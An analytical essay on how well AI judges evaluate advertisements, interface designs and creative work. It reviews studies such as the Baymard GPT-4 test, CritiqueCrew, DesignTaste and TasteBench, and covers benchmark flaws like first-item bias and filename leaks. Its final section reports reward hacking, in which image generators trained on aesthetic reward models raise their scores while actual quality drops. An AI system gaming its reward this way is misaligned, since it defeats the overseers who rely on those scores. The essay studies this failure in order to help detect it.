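With only 30 projects, the true correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Picking the best of many models after seeing the results also overstates how well AI would predict funding in practice, because an overseer would have to choose a model beforehand. The money a project raises depends on price, publicity and the founders' existing following as well as on the idea. Even so, the AI judges outperformed the managers by a large margin, and this is better evidence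 for using AI to forecast demand than agreement with any panel would be.

Matching AI judges to experts also has a weakness, because a judge that reproduced these managers' rankings perfectly would have forecast no better than they did. Csaszar and colleagues mention earlier work in which AI and venture capitalists' assessments of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52, and point out that the two could have shared biases. An overseer who wants to know what will sell should test the judge on past products whose sales she knows, provided the model can't have read about them.

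For advertisements, some of the evidence comes from people's guesses about clicks. *Creative4U* (2025) describes an AI judge for product images on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Its developers collected 8,879 pairs of images, and annotators answered a list of questions about each pair before choosing the image they thought a shopper would be more likely to click. Agreement with these labels shows that the judge can predict the annotators' choices. The developers also removed pairs that were hard to tell apart, which are the ones an advertiser would most need help with. *Creative4U* reports that the judge was also effective in an online test on Taobao. This result is more relevant because real shoppers took part.

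*Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) tests a model that rates predicted interest in clicking an advertisement from 1 to 5. The researchers did not know the true level of interest, so they damaged advertisements and checked whether the score fell. It fell in 11 of 14 cases when they swapped in a product from an unrelated category. Replacing the whole advertisement with neutral filler lowered the average score from 1.47 to 1.14. A useful judge should pass such tests, but detecting a missing advertisement is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

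*PinDCO* (2026) explains that the choice is hard because differences between versions of an advertisement are often too subtle to capture from the content alone, so advertisers rely heavily on how users respond. The usual method is to show each version to a small share of visitors and count the clicks, but this takes many views when there are many versions. If 2% of viewers click on one image and 2.2% on another, detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 80,000 views of each, so testing 100 images would take eight million views.

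An AI judge could cut the 100 images to ten, and the advertiser could then run a click test on those ten at a tenth of the cost. But the judge might reject the image that would have won. The advertiser can estimate that risk by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the click test. If the rejects do as well as the images the judge selected, the judge is no better than picking at random.

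## Interface reviews: the cost of checking AI criticism

A click test can show which of two advertisements attracts more shoppers, but not what a designer should fix. Designers of websites and apps often get that advice from a heuristic evaluation, in which a specialist checks the interface against general principles, such as keeping users informed about what is happening, and lists the faults with suggested fixes. An AI judge can write a similar list in seconds. The overseer can then check each item, but this takes the expert time that the AI is meant to save.

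### The Baymard test of 2023

The best-known test of AI interface reviews is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023 the Baymard Institute, which researches and audits shopping websites, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 screenshots of 12 shopping pages and asked how to improve them. Nielsen (2023) reports in *Unreliability of AI in Evaluating UX Screenshots* that 72% of the suggestions would have wasted effort, 19% were sound and 9% were harmful. GPT-4 also missed 76% of the faults visible in the screenshots.

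Holst (2023), in *Testing ChatGPT-4 for ‘UX Audits’ Shows an 80% Error Rate*, gives the firm's own account, with slightly different percentages. On an average page, GPT-4 made about 15 suggestions, of which three were useful, eleven useless and one harmful. Baymard's auditors had spent 2 to 10 hours on each page and found about 21 faults per page, many of which appear only when someone clicks through the live site. GPT-4 found 14% of those faults.

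Many of the useless suggestions were generic. GPT-4 advised all twelve companies to make their sites work on phones, though it was given only the desktop versions. One suggestion classed as harmful was that Overstock, a furniture retailer, should replace its numbered pages of results with either infinite scrolling or a "load more" button. Baymard's research had found infinite scrolling harmful but favoured the button, so half of the suggestion was good advice.

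A suggestion counted as correct if it matched the findings of Baymard's auditors. They draw on the firm's tests with more than 4,400 shoppers, so their standard is probably better than most. But Baymard sells audits, and GPT-4 might have been marked wrong for reporting a real fault that the auditors had missed. Holst cites a common estimate that specialists reviewing the same page agree only about 60% of the time, though he puts the figure at 80% to 90% for well-trained reviewers. So an outside specialist would also have lost marks under this method.

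Nielsen, who devised ten principles that many heuristic evaluations use, estimated whether GPT-4's list would save time for an expert. He assumed that a full review takes six hours. Since 57% of the faults were visible on a single screen, he allotted 3.4 hours to finding those. GPT-4 found 24% of them, which would save 0.8 hours. Rejecting the bad suggestions would take about an hour, so the expert would lose 0.2 hours overall.

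That hour was a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. It amounts to five minutes for each of twelve bad suggestions, and at four minutes each the expert would neither save nor lose time. On the other hand, Nielsen allowed no time for confirming the good suggestions. He also assumed that an expert who already knows a quarter of the faults needs a quarter less time, although she still has to check the whole page for the rest.

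### Few good comments, and fewer new ones

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UICrit*, found an even lower success rate with an early version of Google's Gemini. Seven designers wrote their own criticisms of 983 app screens and then decided which of Gemini's were valid. They accepted 776 of its 5,927 comments, or 13%. Only one designer reviewed each screen, so each comment's validity depended on one person's judgment, and six of the seven designers had two years' experience or less.

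Of the 776 valid comments, 520 repeated something the designer had already written. The other 256 were new, which is one for every 23 comments she read. If an overseer has already reviewed a design, the AI contributes only the faults the overseer hadn't noted.

Duan and colleagues improved Gemini's comments by showing it similar screens with designers' criticisms of them. In one small trial on six screens, raters gave each comment 1 point if it was valid and half a point if it was partly valid. Without examples, Gemini wrote 45 comments that averaged 0.24 points. With eight examples, it wrote 11 that averaged 0.44, but the total fell from about 11 points to about 5. The examples reduced the time needed to check the comments, but Gemini missed more faults.

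*AI Heuristic UX Evaluations with a 95% Accuracy Rate (Human-Level Accuracy)* (Holst, 2025) describes a March 2025 test by two Microsoft researchers that showed the same trade-off. The AI reviews were 50% to 75% accurate, but the most accurate setting missed 13 of the 16 faults that a human expert had found.

### Who decides that a fault is real

More recent results look far better. *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps' User Interface Design Better than Users?* (Hahne, 2026) describes an experiment by Shristi Shrestha and Anas Mahmoud at Louisiana State University. They gave GPT-4o the code for 15 screens from open-source apps, including a crypto wallet and a nutrition tracker, with a short prompt asking for problems and fixes. Fifteen professional app developers judged the results and agreed that a reported problem was real about 82% of the time. GPT-4o also found more than twice as many usability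 problems as human reviewers did.

The 20% and 82% accuracy figures, recorded three years apart, come from different tests, so they don't show that accuracy rose. Baymard asked whether a suggestion matched what specialists would advise after hours of study, while the Louisiana team asked whether developers accepted a problem once they had read about it. The second test is easier to pass because most screens lack something that a developer will agree they should have, and developers may accept even a minor point if it is well explained.

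Some of the extra findings were useful without being usability problems. On a login screen, the tool reported that the app stored password data for longer than necessary, a security fault that no user would see. The developers considered some other warnings trivial. The tool found twice as many faults as people did, but there was no complete list of each screen's faults to show how many it missed.

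Reading the code probably helped, because a screenshot can't show whether a progress indicator appears after the user presses a button. A detailed expert checklist made GPT-4o better at routine checks but worse at finding deeper problems.

A stricter standard is whether a fault also turns up when people use the app. *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?* (2024) used both user tests and expert judgement to check an AI tool's predictions for two iPhone apps. Between 61% and 66% of the predicted faults were valid, but the tool found only 35% to 38% of all faults. The paper therefore recommends the tool as a supplement to user testing, mainly for small teams.

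*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) reports much higher coverage. Its AI reviews found 73% and 77% of the faults in two apps, compared with 57% and 63% for five experienced evaluators. These percentages depend on how researchers compile the full list of faults. If they pool only what the AI and the evaluators reported, for example, the list omits any fault that everyone missed, which makes both sets of percentages higher.

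Even an accurate criticism may not be worth acting on. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), the faults found only in the model's evaluation included zoom buttons that were too small, a fair complaint, and map credits that took up space. Suppliers of map data often require those credits, so a designer who removed them could break the licence.

*Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on each of 30 websites. The runs agreed 84% of the time on whether a fault existed, but only 56% of the time on how severe it was. An overseer who saves time by checking only the faults that one run rates as severe could easily miss faults that another run would rate as severe.

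### Predicting first impressions

Designers also want to know people's impressions of an interface, whether or not it has identifiable faults. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can predict those impressions. Crowdworkers rated 30 designs, including landing pages, receipts and catalogues, from 1 to 7 on nine factors, such as whether a design looked easy to use, trustworthy or interesting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 rated the same designs, and each came within one point of the human score more than 75% of the time.

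As in WPP's test, a model that gave every design the same rating could have scored well here. Most of the designs were professional work, and the average human ratings for ease of use, clarity, visual hierarchy and memorability were all between 5.8 and 6.3. The correlations are better evidence, and Luera and colleagues describe them as moderately strong. When the models compared two designs, they agreed with people more often if the two designs' human ratings were far apart.

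Assessments here were judged against an impression of a still picture. People may still struggle to buy something on a checkout page that looks easy to use. Human ratings are also an inexpensive alternative to AI, since 500 ratings of a design cost $75 before fees, or 15 cents each. At that rate, a designer could have 50 people rate each of two screens for $15.

### CritiqueCrew and planted faults

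Researchers can count missed faults exactly if they plant the faults themselves. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CritiqueCrew* to test a reviewing tool for Figma, a popular design program. The tool has GPT-4o criticise a design separately as a user-experience specialist, a product manager and an engineer. A coordinating component then combines the comments and points out conflicts, such as when the product manager wants a button in the brand's colour but the specialist finds the contrast too low. Designers can question each reviewer and apply suggested fixes with one click.

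In the first study, 24 professional designers spent 20 minutes on each of two designs. They used CritiqueCrew for one and SpecAI, an existing tool that displays a fixed list of problems, for the other. Each design contained about 16 planted faults. The designers resolved an average of 9.6 with CritiqueCrew and 8.0 with SpecAI. In the second study, 24 other designers resolved 11.1 faults with the three reviewers and 9.9 with a single GPT-4o reviewer that covered all three roles.

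So even the most successful group left about five faults in place. The comparison with SpecAI may also favor CritiqueCrew, because the team chose faults that matched CritiqueCrew's three roles. Counting planted faults also leaves out any damage a designer does by following bad advice about the rest of the design. The team's other measure makes up for this. Three senior designers rated the results from 1 to 7 without knowing which tool had produced which design. Designs made with CritiqueCrew averaged 5.2, against 4.3 with SpecAI, and designs made with three reviewers averaged 5.8, against 5.0 with one.

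This is good evidence that some AI criticism is more useful than other AI criticism. It can't show how much better designers do with either tool than alone, because every designer had an AI tool.

Participants' trust was a poor measure of the tool's quality. On a five-point scale, trust in the full version of CritiqueCrew averaged 3.8 in the first study and 2.9 in the second. This may be because the first group compared it with SpecAI, while the second compared it with another version of CritiqueCrew.

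One designer complained that SpecAI's vague comments forced him to stop and work out whether there was a problem. CritiqueCrew's explanations and previews shorten that step, but Chen and colleagues warn that one-click repairs can make an AI's false claims more damaging.

### When an AI review saves money

In a hypothetical example, a page has 20 faults worth fixing. An expert who charges $100 an hour finds 16 of them in six hours. An AI tool makes 40 suggestions, of which 30% are worth acting on, so it finds 12 faults. The expert takes five minutes to check each suggestion and always judges correctly, so checking all 40 takes 200 minutes and costs $333. If she both reviews the page and checks the AI's list, she finds 18 faults in total, because she had already found 10 of the AI's 12.

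Suppose a novice paid $40 an hour checks the list instead. At eight minutes per suggestion, his time costs $213. He wrongly rejects three of the 12 good suggestions and accepts seven of the 28 bad ones, and each useless change costs $100 to build. The table adds the cost of missed faults, in lost sales or later repairs.

| | Cost of review and useless changes | Faults missed | Total if a missed fault costs $50 | Total if it costs $500 |
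|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 20 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expert review | $600 | 4 | $800 | $2,600 |
| AI list, expert checks | $333 | 8 | $733 | $4,333 |
| Expert review and checked AI list | $933 | 2 | $1,033 | $1,933 |
| AI list, novice checks | $913 | 11 | $1,463 | $6,413 |

Replacing the expert's review with a checked AI list saves $267 but misses four more faults, so it pays only if a missed fault costs less than $67. Above $167, it is worth paying for both, because the AI's two additional faults then justify the $333 spent on checking. In between, the expert should work alone. (Below $28, no review is worth its price.)

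The AI's advantage disappears if checking is slow. At nine minutes per suggestion, the expert would spend six hours on the AI's list and still find fewer faults than she would have found herself. Holst argues that this is the usual outcome, because telling good advice from bad requires going through the page in detail. That is plausible for advice about how shoppers behave, but less so for a complaint that grey text is too faint, which a designer can check in seconds with a contrast tool.

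A low share of good suggestions has the same effect. If only 15% were worth acting on, finding the same 12 faults would mean checking 80 suggestions, which would take 400 minutes.

The novice's time is cheaper than the expert's, but his mistakes cost more than he saves. Nielsen warned in 2023 that junior staff would overlook several of the bad suggestions. When a missed fault costs $50, the team would do better to skip the review. Once it costs more than about $100, the novice with an AI list is better than no review, and a small firm without a specialist may have no other choice.

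These sums leave out the harm that following a bad suggestion could do. Holst describes a large American retailer whose conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) rose by 1% after it replaced the dots indicating additional product images with thumbnails. Following an AI's advice to do the reverse could cost such a company far more than $100.

The share of good suggestions has probably risen since these experiments. The Louisiana tool and CritiqueCrew both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, a study from a different field, King and Worthington (2026) found AI-written reviews of research articles better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. With better suggestions, a checker has less checking to do for each fault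 found, but may also become less attentive and so more likely to miss the few bad suggestions.

### Criticism that takes seconds to check

Another way to reduce the work of checking is to limit the AI to observations that anyone can confirm. Baymard now sells a tool, UX-Ray, in which AI identifies the patterns on a page, such as whether a gallery uses thumbnails or dots. Baymard's *2026 Progress* explains that the AI never writes the advice, which comes from the firm's researchers' guidelines. The tool covered 39 guidelines at first, 154 by January 2026 and 346 by May. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen wrote that this growth made him more hopeful about AI's judgement of usability, but it is weak evidence for that, because people had already decided which patterns are good.

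Holst reports that UX-Ray agrees with Baymard's own auditors 95% of the time, based on 79 websites. Baymard includes a guideline only after the tool has reached 95% on it. If Baymard used the same websites to select guidelines and to test the tool, the tool's accuracy on new websites is probably somewhat lower.

A tool that is 95% accurate can still give many false warnings. Suppose a site breaks 35 of the 346 guidelines, and the tool correctly judges 95% of the guidelines the site breaks and 95% of those it follows. It would report about 33 real faults and 16 false ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong.

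Those false warnings would be easy to dismiss, since anybody can look at the gallery and see that it already has thumbnails. The opposite error is harder to catch, because if the tool mistakes dots for thumbnails, it reports no fault and the overseer has no warning to check.

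## DesignTaste and TasteBench: how a benchmark of taste can mislead

An overseer who has no time to test an AI tool can consult a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score competing systems. Two benchmarks of taste from the autumn of 2026 show why she needs to know how researchers produced the scores. DesignTaste uses an AI judge to compare image generators with prize-winning designers. TasteBench tests AI judges against experts, and in its first version, always choosing the first item got 96% of the answers right.

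### Six image generators against award-winning designs

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 100 posters that had won a German, Austrian and Swiss award and 303 winners of the ADC Annual Awards, which cover 20 categories, including packaging, books and advertising. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol used each winning work and public information about it to write a brief that gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One brief was for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that swimmers need a ticket. Six commercial generators then made one image for each brief without seeing the winning work.

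The same gpt-6.1-sol scored all 2,821 images one at a time, with no information about who made them or which had won awards. It gave each image a whole number from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria. The overall score, out of 100, weights originality at 30%, thematic and aesthetic expression at 20% each, and visual organisation and formal completion at 15% each.

ArtArk, a Chinese generator, was the only one of the six to score higher than the prize-winners on average. It scored 79.6 against their 78.3 on posters and 80.7 against 80.3 on the ADC works. All six scored 4 to 16 points lower than the winners on originality.

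The ADC result is close to a draw. ArtArk scored higher than the winning work on 148 briefs and lower on 141, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 70% of the time. The poster result, 57 to 35, is harder to explain by chance, since coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. But this calculation accounts only for chance in which posters were sampled. It doesn't test whether gpt-6.1-sol judges posters well.

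### How the weight on originality decides the winner

Chen and colleagues give no reason for setting originality at 30%. The choice matters because ArtArk beats the winning posters on the other four criteria and loses on this one. Averaged over the other four in their existing proportions, ArtArk leads by 4.4 points. On originality it trails by 5.8. If w is the weight on originality, then

ArtArk's lead = 4.4 × (1 − w) − 5.8 × w

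ArtArk leads by 1.4 points at 30%, but the prize-winners lead by 78.0 to 77.3 at 50%. The two are tied at 4.4 / (4.4 + 5.8), or about 43%. Chen and colleagues publish the exact crossover points in an appendix, 43.3% for posters and 35.7% for the ADC works. The overall scores in the table are recalculated from the published averages for each criterion.

| Weighting | Posters, prize-winners | Posters, ArtArk | ADC, prize-winners | ADC, ArtArk |
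|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| All five criteria equal | 78.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Originality at 50% | 78.0 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 79.3 |
| Visual organisation left out | 79.7 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 80.4 |

No single weighting is correct. A shop that needs a readable sale poster might give originality 10% of the weight, and a prize jury might give it half. With equal weights, two of OpenAI's generators also score slightly higher than the ADC winners, so whether ArtArk is the only generator to beat the professionals depends on the weights. Its first place among the generators is much less sensitive to them. On posters, it has the highest average of any generator on every criterion, so it would stay first under any weighting.

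The last row of the table shows that ArtArk's lead on posters depends entirely on visual organisation, which covers layout, contrast and spacing. All six generators beat the winning posters on this criterion, where the winners scored lowest. The award jury may have accepted weak layouts because the ideas were strong. Or the layouts may be deliberately rough, and gpt-6.1-sol may have marked them down for it. Its prompt said that intentional roughness can succeed, but the model may still be unable to tell intentional roughness from a mistake.

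The names of the criteria can mislead too. ArtArk's largest lead on the ADC works, 4.9 points, is on "Formal Completion". For these works, the judge is instructed to assess how well the design communicates with its audience under that heading, though the name sounds like a measure of finish.

### What the judge saw

For each winning work, gpt-6.1-sol saw only the first image on the award's web page, which might show a detail or a single frame of a film. This is fair enough for a poster but less fair to an interactive installation, whose merits may not show in a photograph. A generator's entry loses nothing this way, because it consists of a single image.

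Some of ArtArk's largest leads were in categories of this kind: 9.4 points for interactive work, 7.9 for experiential design and 4.1 for architecture and interiors. These make up only 22 of the 303 briefs, but without them ArtArk and the ADC winners are level. Choosing which categories to drop after seeing the results can produce almost any answer, though. Leaving out packaging instead, where ArtArk trailed by 3.1 points, would double its overall lead. The average depends on which kinds of work the organisers included and how many briefs each had.

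The marks are also coarse compared with the differences being measured. One extra mark for originality adds 3 points to a work's total, so ArtArk's lead on posters would disappear if the judge had given one more mark for originality to 46 of the 100 winning posters. On the ADC works, 40 of the 303 would be enough. Many totals also repeat. Of the 56 that Chen and colleagues print for eight example briefs, 22 are either 74 or 77. A work gets one of those totals if, for instance, it receives a 6 or 7 for originality and an 8 on everything else. A judge that keeps giving the same few patterns of marks is poorly suited to measuring a gap of one point.

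### No designer checked the scores

The appendices report no ratings by designers, so it is unknown how often gpt-6.1-sol would agree with designers about these images. Chen and colleagues say that designers' evaluations are "subjective and costly" and that they chose a model with fixed prompts so that others could reproduce and use the benchmark. They suggest evaluation by designers as future work.

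Reproducibility is an advantage, but it doesn't make the scores valid. As a basic check, five designers could each have compared ArtArk's poster with the winning one for all 100 briefs. At half a minute a pair and the $200 an hour that Edwards and colleagues assumed for an expert, this would have cost about $830.

The team could also have checked the judge, gpt-6.1-sol, against the awards by testing whether it scored winning entries higher than entries the jury had turned down. Without some such test, the largest gaps are hard to interpret. The judge gave an award-winning advertisement for Squarespace's domain names 65 points and ArtArk's version 87. ArtArk's version may have been much better, but the judge may instead have missed what the jury admired, or scored AI work higher in general.

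### Who made the winning generator

Chen and colleagues introduce ArtArk only as one of six leading commercial models, and their paper has no statement of competing interests. Yet the benchmark's code and data are in a GitHub account named ArtArk-AI. According to a promotional article, 中金在线's *谁在定义AI设计的新入口？* (2026), the company Jinhua Zhineng (进化智能) offers ArtArk both as a model for developers and as a design platform.

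A second promotional article, 中华网's *拿下四项第一的ArtArk，背后是两个清华人* (2026), names the company's chief executive as Li Jiaxiang and its chief technology officer as Chen Zhou, who also directs a research centre at Tsinghua University's institute in Shenzhen. The DesignTaste paper lists the same two names with the surnames last: Zhou Chen as first author and JiaXiang Li as a corresponding author, both affiliated with the Shenzhen institute. Neither the article nor the paper states that they are the same people, so the link rests on the matching names, the institute and the name of the account. That is enough to treat DesignTaste as a benchmark whose makers probably have a stake in the winner.

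A stake in the results doesn't make the scores false. 中华网 reports that ArtArk also came first of 38 text-to-image models in a November ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, based on 751,234 votes from people who didn't know which model had made which image. Those votes support ArtArk's place among the models, but not the claim that it beats prize-winning designers, because voters were comparing models with each other. First place can also reflect a very small lead. In SuperCLUE's ranking of image editors, ArtArk led by 1341.2 to 1339.0. If the scores follow the scale used in chess, as such rankings usually do, it would win 50.3% of its comparisons with the runner-up.

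The commercial stake matters most for choices that have no right answer, such as the weights, the judge, its prompts and the selection of awards. Each choice in DesignTaste is defensible, but a team with the same data and no generator to sell might have weighted originality at 50% and announced that no AI system can match professional designers. Readers have similar reason to be cautious about figures from Contra, Baymard and WPP, which also sell something those figures make more attractive.

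Disclosure would let readers discount the result, and publishing the weights and prompts before making any images would make it much harder to choose them to suit the result. An outside team could also repeat the test with a different judge. Chen and colleagues have made that fairly easy by releasing the briefs, the prompts and a record of revisions.

### A test that rewarded choosing the first item

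DesignTaste shows its judge one image at a time, so the order of the images can't influence the scores. A test that uses pairs has to account for order, and TasteBench at first did not. Its makers, at the company Chance AI, found the fault themselves and published it. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 250 pairs: 80 of visual work such as posters and photographs, 60 of books, 60 of brands, and 50 of technical work such as interface designs and software diagrams. Three experts chose the better item in each pair, and an AI judge was supposed to make the same choices.

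In 239 of the 250 pairs, the better item came first, so a rule that always chose the first item scored 0.956. Claude Sonnet 5, one of five AI models that the team later tested on the same pairs in a shuffled order, also scored 0.956. A reader comparing the two scores could conclude that the rule and the model have equal taste, even though the rule uses only the order of the items.

A lopsided test also flatters judges that have some taste. Suppose an AI judge simply picks the first item on 40% of pairs and gets 80% of the others right. On pairs arranged like TasteBench's, it would score

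0.4 × 0.956 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.86

If the better item came first only half the time, it would score 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Randomizing which item comes first corrects this. Wu and colleagues released a tool that does so, and on a subset of 107 pairs it reduced the share with the better item first from 92% to just under 50%.

Randomising the order stops a judge from scoring better by picking the first item, but it doesn't show how often the judge does so. The swap test that exposed Qwen 3 8B's bias would show this, because the judge in the example would contradict itself on 40% of the pairs.

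Order could have influenced the experts too. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the experts saw the pairs shuffled, and three people who always chose the first item would have produced nearly the same labels. The experts preferred the second item in 11 visual pairs, so they were evidently looking at those. In the book, brand and technology pairs, the better item always came first, so we can't tell from the labels whether the experts were looking at the items.

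### Answers in the filenames

The second fault was in the filenames. Some contained a word that revealed which item the makers considered good, and a rule that read only the filenames scored 0.912. Test makers often leave such clues because they name files for their own convenience. Wu and colleagues give "real_" and "v2_final" as examples of labels to look for. The fix is to replace every name with a meaningless code and then confirm that a rule using only the names does no better than chance.

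Wu and colleagues don't report whether the five AI models could see the filenames, so it's unclear whether the clue helped them. The clue can't explain all of their success, because the filename rule was right on only 83% of the book pairs, while all five models were right on every one.

### Pairs that were too easy

Even with the sides shuffled, all five models scored 1.0 on the book, brand and technology pairs. On visual pairs they scored between 0.84 and 0.91. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the pairs were too easy, and their other figures support this. The three experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs. For 225 pairs, the team had recorded which item it intended as the better one, and the experts agreed with that choice every time. The task was to tell apart examples that had been deliberately chosen as good or bad.

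As with landing pages of mixed quality, a judge's success on these pairs doesn't show how it would choose between two good works. The scores also can't be used to rank the judges, because the best and worst models were only six visual pairs apart. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that the team used as a last-minute substitute, did better than GPT-5.6 Terra.

The team planned to filter out unreliable labels by requiring at least 60% agreement among the experts. But when three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree, so the filter couldn't remove anything. The two-out-of-three rule in WritingPreferenceBench has the same problem. A stricter filter would have removed pairs on which the experts split, which are often the ones that test taste. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may discard contested work that is interesting.

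They also tried to make a harder test from the same material. They selected 107 pairs, including visual pairs that the models had got wrong, and the models' visual scores fell to between 0.68 and 0.83. Choosing pairs by the models' errors guarantees lower scores, so the drop doesn't measure their skill. The models still scored 1.0 on the book, brand and technology pairs. The only fix is to collect new pairs in which both items are good, such as two professional covers for the same book, and to treat any category with perfect scores as untested.

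### Checks for any judge of creative work

An overseer can check for all these faults with a hundred or so pairs of works from past jobs. Swapping the order takes one extra run. If the verdict on a pair changes with the order, it is unusable, and a person should decide that pair. When the judge scores works singly, as gpt-6.1-sol did, the overseer can also have it compare the leading candidates directly, in both orders, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

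Hiding names means changing the filename and removing designers' names, agency logos and comments stored inside the file. To check for leaks, she can give the judge the names without the works. On 100 pairs, a judge that is only guessing will rarely get more than 60 right.

The overseer can readily find hard pairs in old shortlists, since the last work accepted and the first one rejected were presumably close. Results on these pairs should be counted separately. A judge that gets 95 of 100 pairs right may have got all 80 easy pairs right but only 15 of the 20 hard ones, and its 75% accuracy on the hard pairs is what matters for choosing among finalists.

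The overseer should settle the weights before anyone sees a score, with the client if there is one. Once the scores are in, she can try other weights that the client would also have accepted. If the winner changes, the scores don't establish which work is best, and she needs to look at the works themselves.

The last check is to compare the AI judge's choices with those of a fresh panel of people who didn't write the rubric, didn't rate any examples given to the judge and have nothing to gain from the result. For DesignTaste, that would mean showing designers each winning poster beside ArtArk's, unlabelled and in random order, and excluding anyone who recognised the winner. The AI judge gave ArtArk's poster the higher score on 57 of the 100 briefs. If the designers preferred it on only 30, ArtArk's lead would reflect only gpt-6.1-sol's taste, and a client who wanted to impress designers could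 ignore it.

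## Image generators trained on automated aesthetic scores

The AI judge in DesignTaste scored finished posters, so anyone who doubted a score could look at the poster. Developers also use AI scores to train image generators. A flaw in the judge then affects every image the trained generator makes, and an overseer who orders a poster from the generator relies on scores she never sees.

### From votes to training

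People first compare pairs of images made for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Then a generator makes new images, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator to make more images like the high-scoring ones. Once people's choices have been collected, the rest of the process can run without human review.

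*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen et al., 2025) describes a common way to adjust the generator. The generator makes 16 images for one prompt, and the program measures how many standard deviations each score lies from the group's average. If the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an image that scores 21 counts as +2 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 19.5 counts as −1 and becomes less likely. On this scale, small differences in score count as much as large ones. Even if all 16 images are excellent, the generator moves toward the images that the judge scores slightly higher.

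The best-known public reward models date from 2023. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ImageReward was trained on 137,000 human preferences, PickScore on users' choices among more than 500,000 images, and HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, on 798,000 choices. HPSv3 followed in 2025 with 1.5 million pairs. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images without knowing which models made them.

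### Choosing the best of a hundred

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the images has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the chosen image's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

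Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the winner's score of 3.5 is expected to be half quality, about 1.8, and half luck. Selection is still well worth doing, since a random choice would average 0 and even a perfect judge would have found an image of quality 2.5. A second judge with independent errors would score the winner 1.8 on average, so an overseer who wants to know how good it is should use a second judge rather than the one that chose it.

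With errors of this kind, searching more images always helps, and the best-scoring of 10,000 would have an expected quality of 2.7. But real judges can also have blind spots. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a defect that lowers its quality by 2 points and raises its score by 10. Among 100 images, there is about a 10% chance that any has the defect, and the top-scoring image's expected quality falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Among 10,000 images, about ten have the defect, and one of them almost certainly gets the top score. The top-scoring image's expected quality is then −0.9, which is worse than that of an image picked at random.

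Training searches through a very large number of images. In the main experiments by Ban and colleagues, the generator made 1,152 images at every step, or more than 170,000 in 150 steps. Training also changes the generator, so a defect that earns a high score becomes more common in the next batch, and one that appeared once in 1,000 images can become routine. By contrast, if somebody picks the best of 100 images and the winner has a defect, the next 100 are no more likely to have it.

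### When scores rise and quality falls

Mao and colleagues report a case of reward hacking. Training the generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised its average score from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators rated the image quality lower than before.

The damage may appear only late in training. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the score used for training and a separate PickScore check rose together at first, but later the PickScore check stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added unrequested people, because the reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, and it drifted toward an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style. A stalled check is a good reason to stop training, but a rising check is weaker evidence that training is going well, because two reward models can make the same mistakes.

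Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for mistakes that reward models share. They trained the generator Janus-Pro on several kinds of score. Training on HPS produced glaring, oversaturated colours, and training on an object detector produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Under every score they tried, the generator also made structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

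The team then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had a visible defect and one that didn't, and checked which image each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
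| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward (the proposed repair) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did about as well as chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA gave the defective image the higher score more often than chance would easily explain, perhaps because a picture with an extra arm can still be sharp and colourful. The object detector mostly scored the two images equally, since a warped racket is still recognisable as a racket.

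ArtifactReward is a general-purpose vision model prompted to answer whether an image contains unrealistic defects. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "no". Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording automatically. If those images overlap with the test pairs, its 80% accuracy is somewhat inflated.

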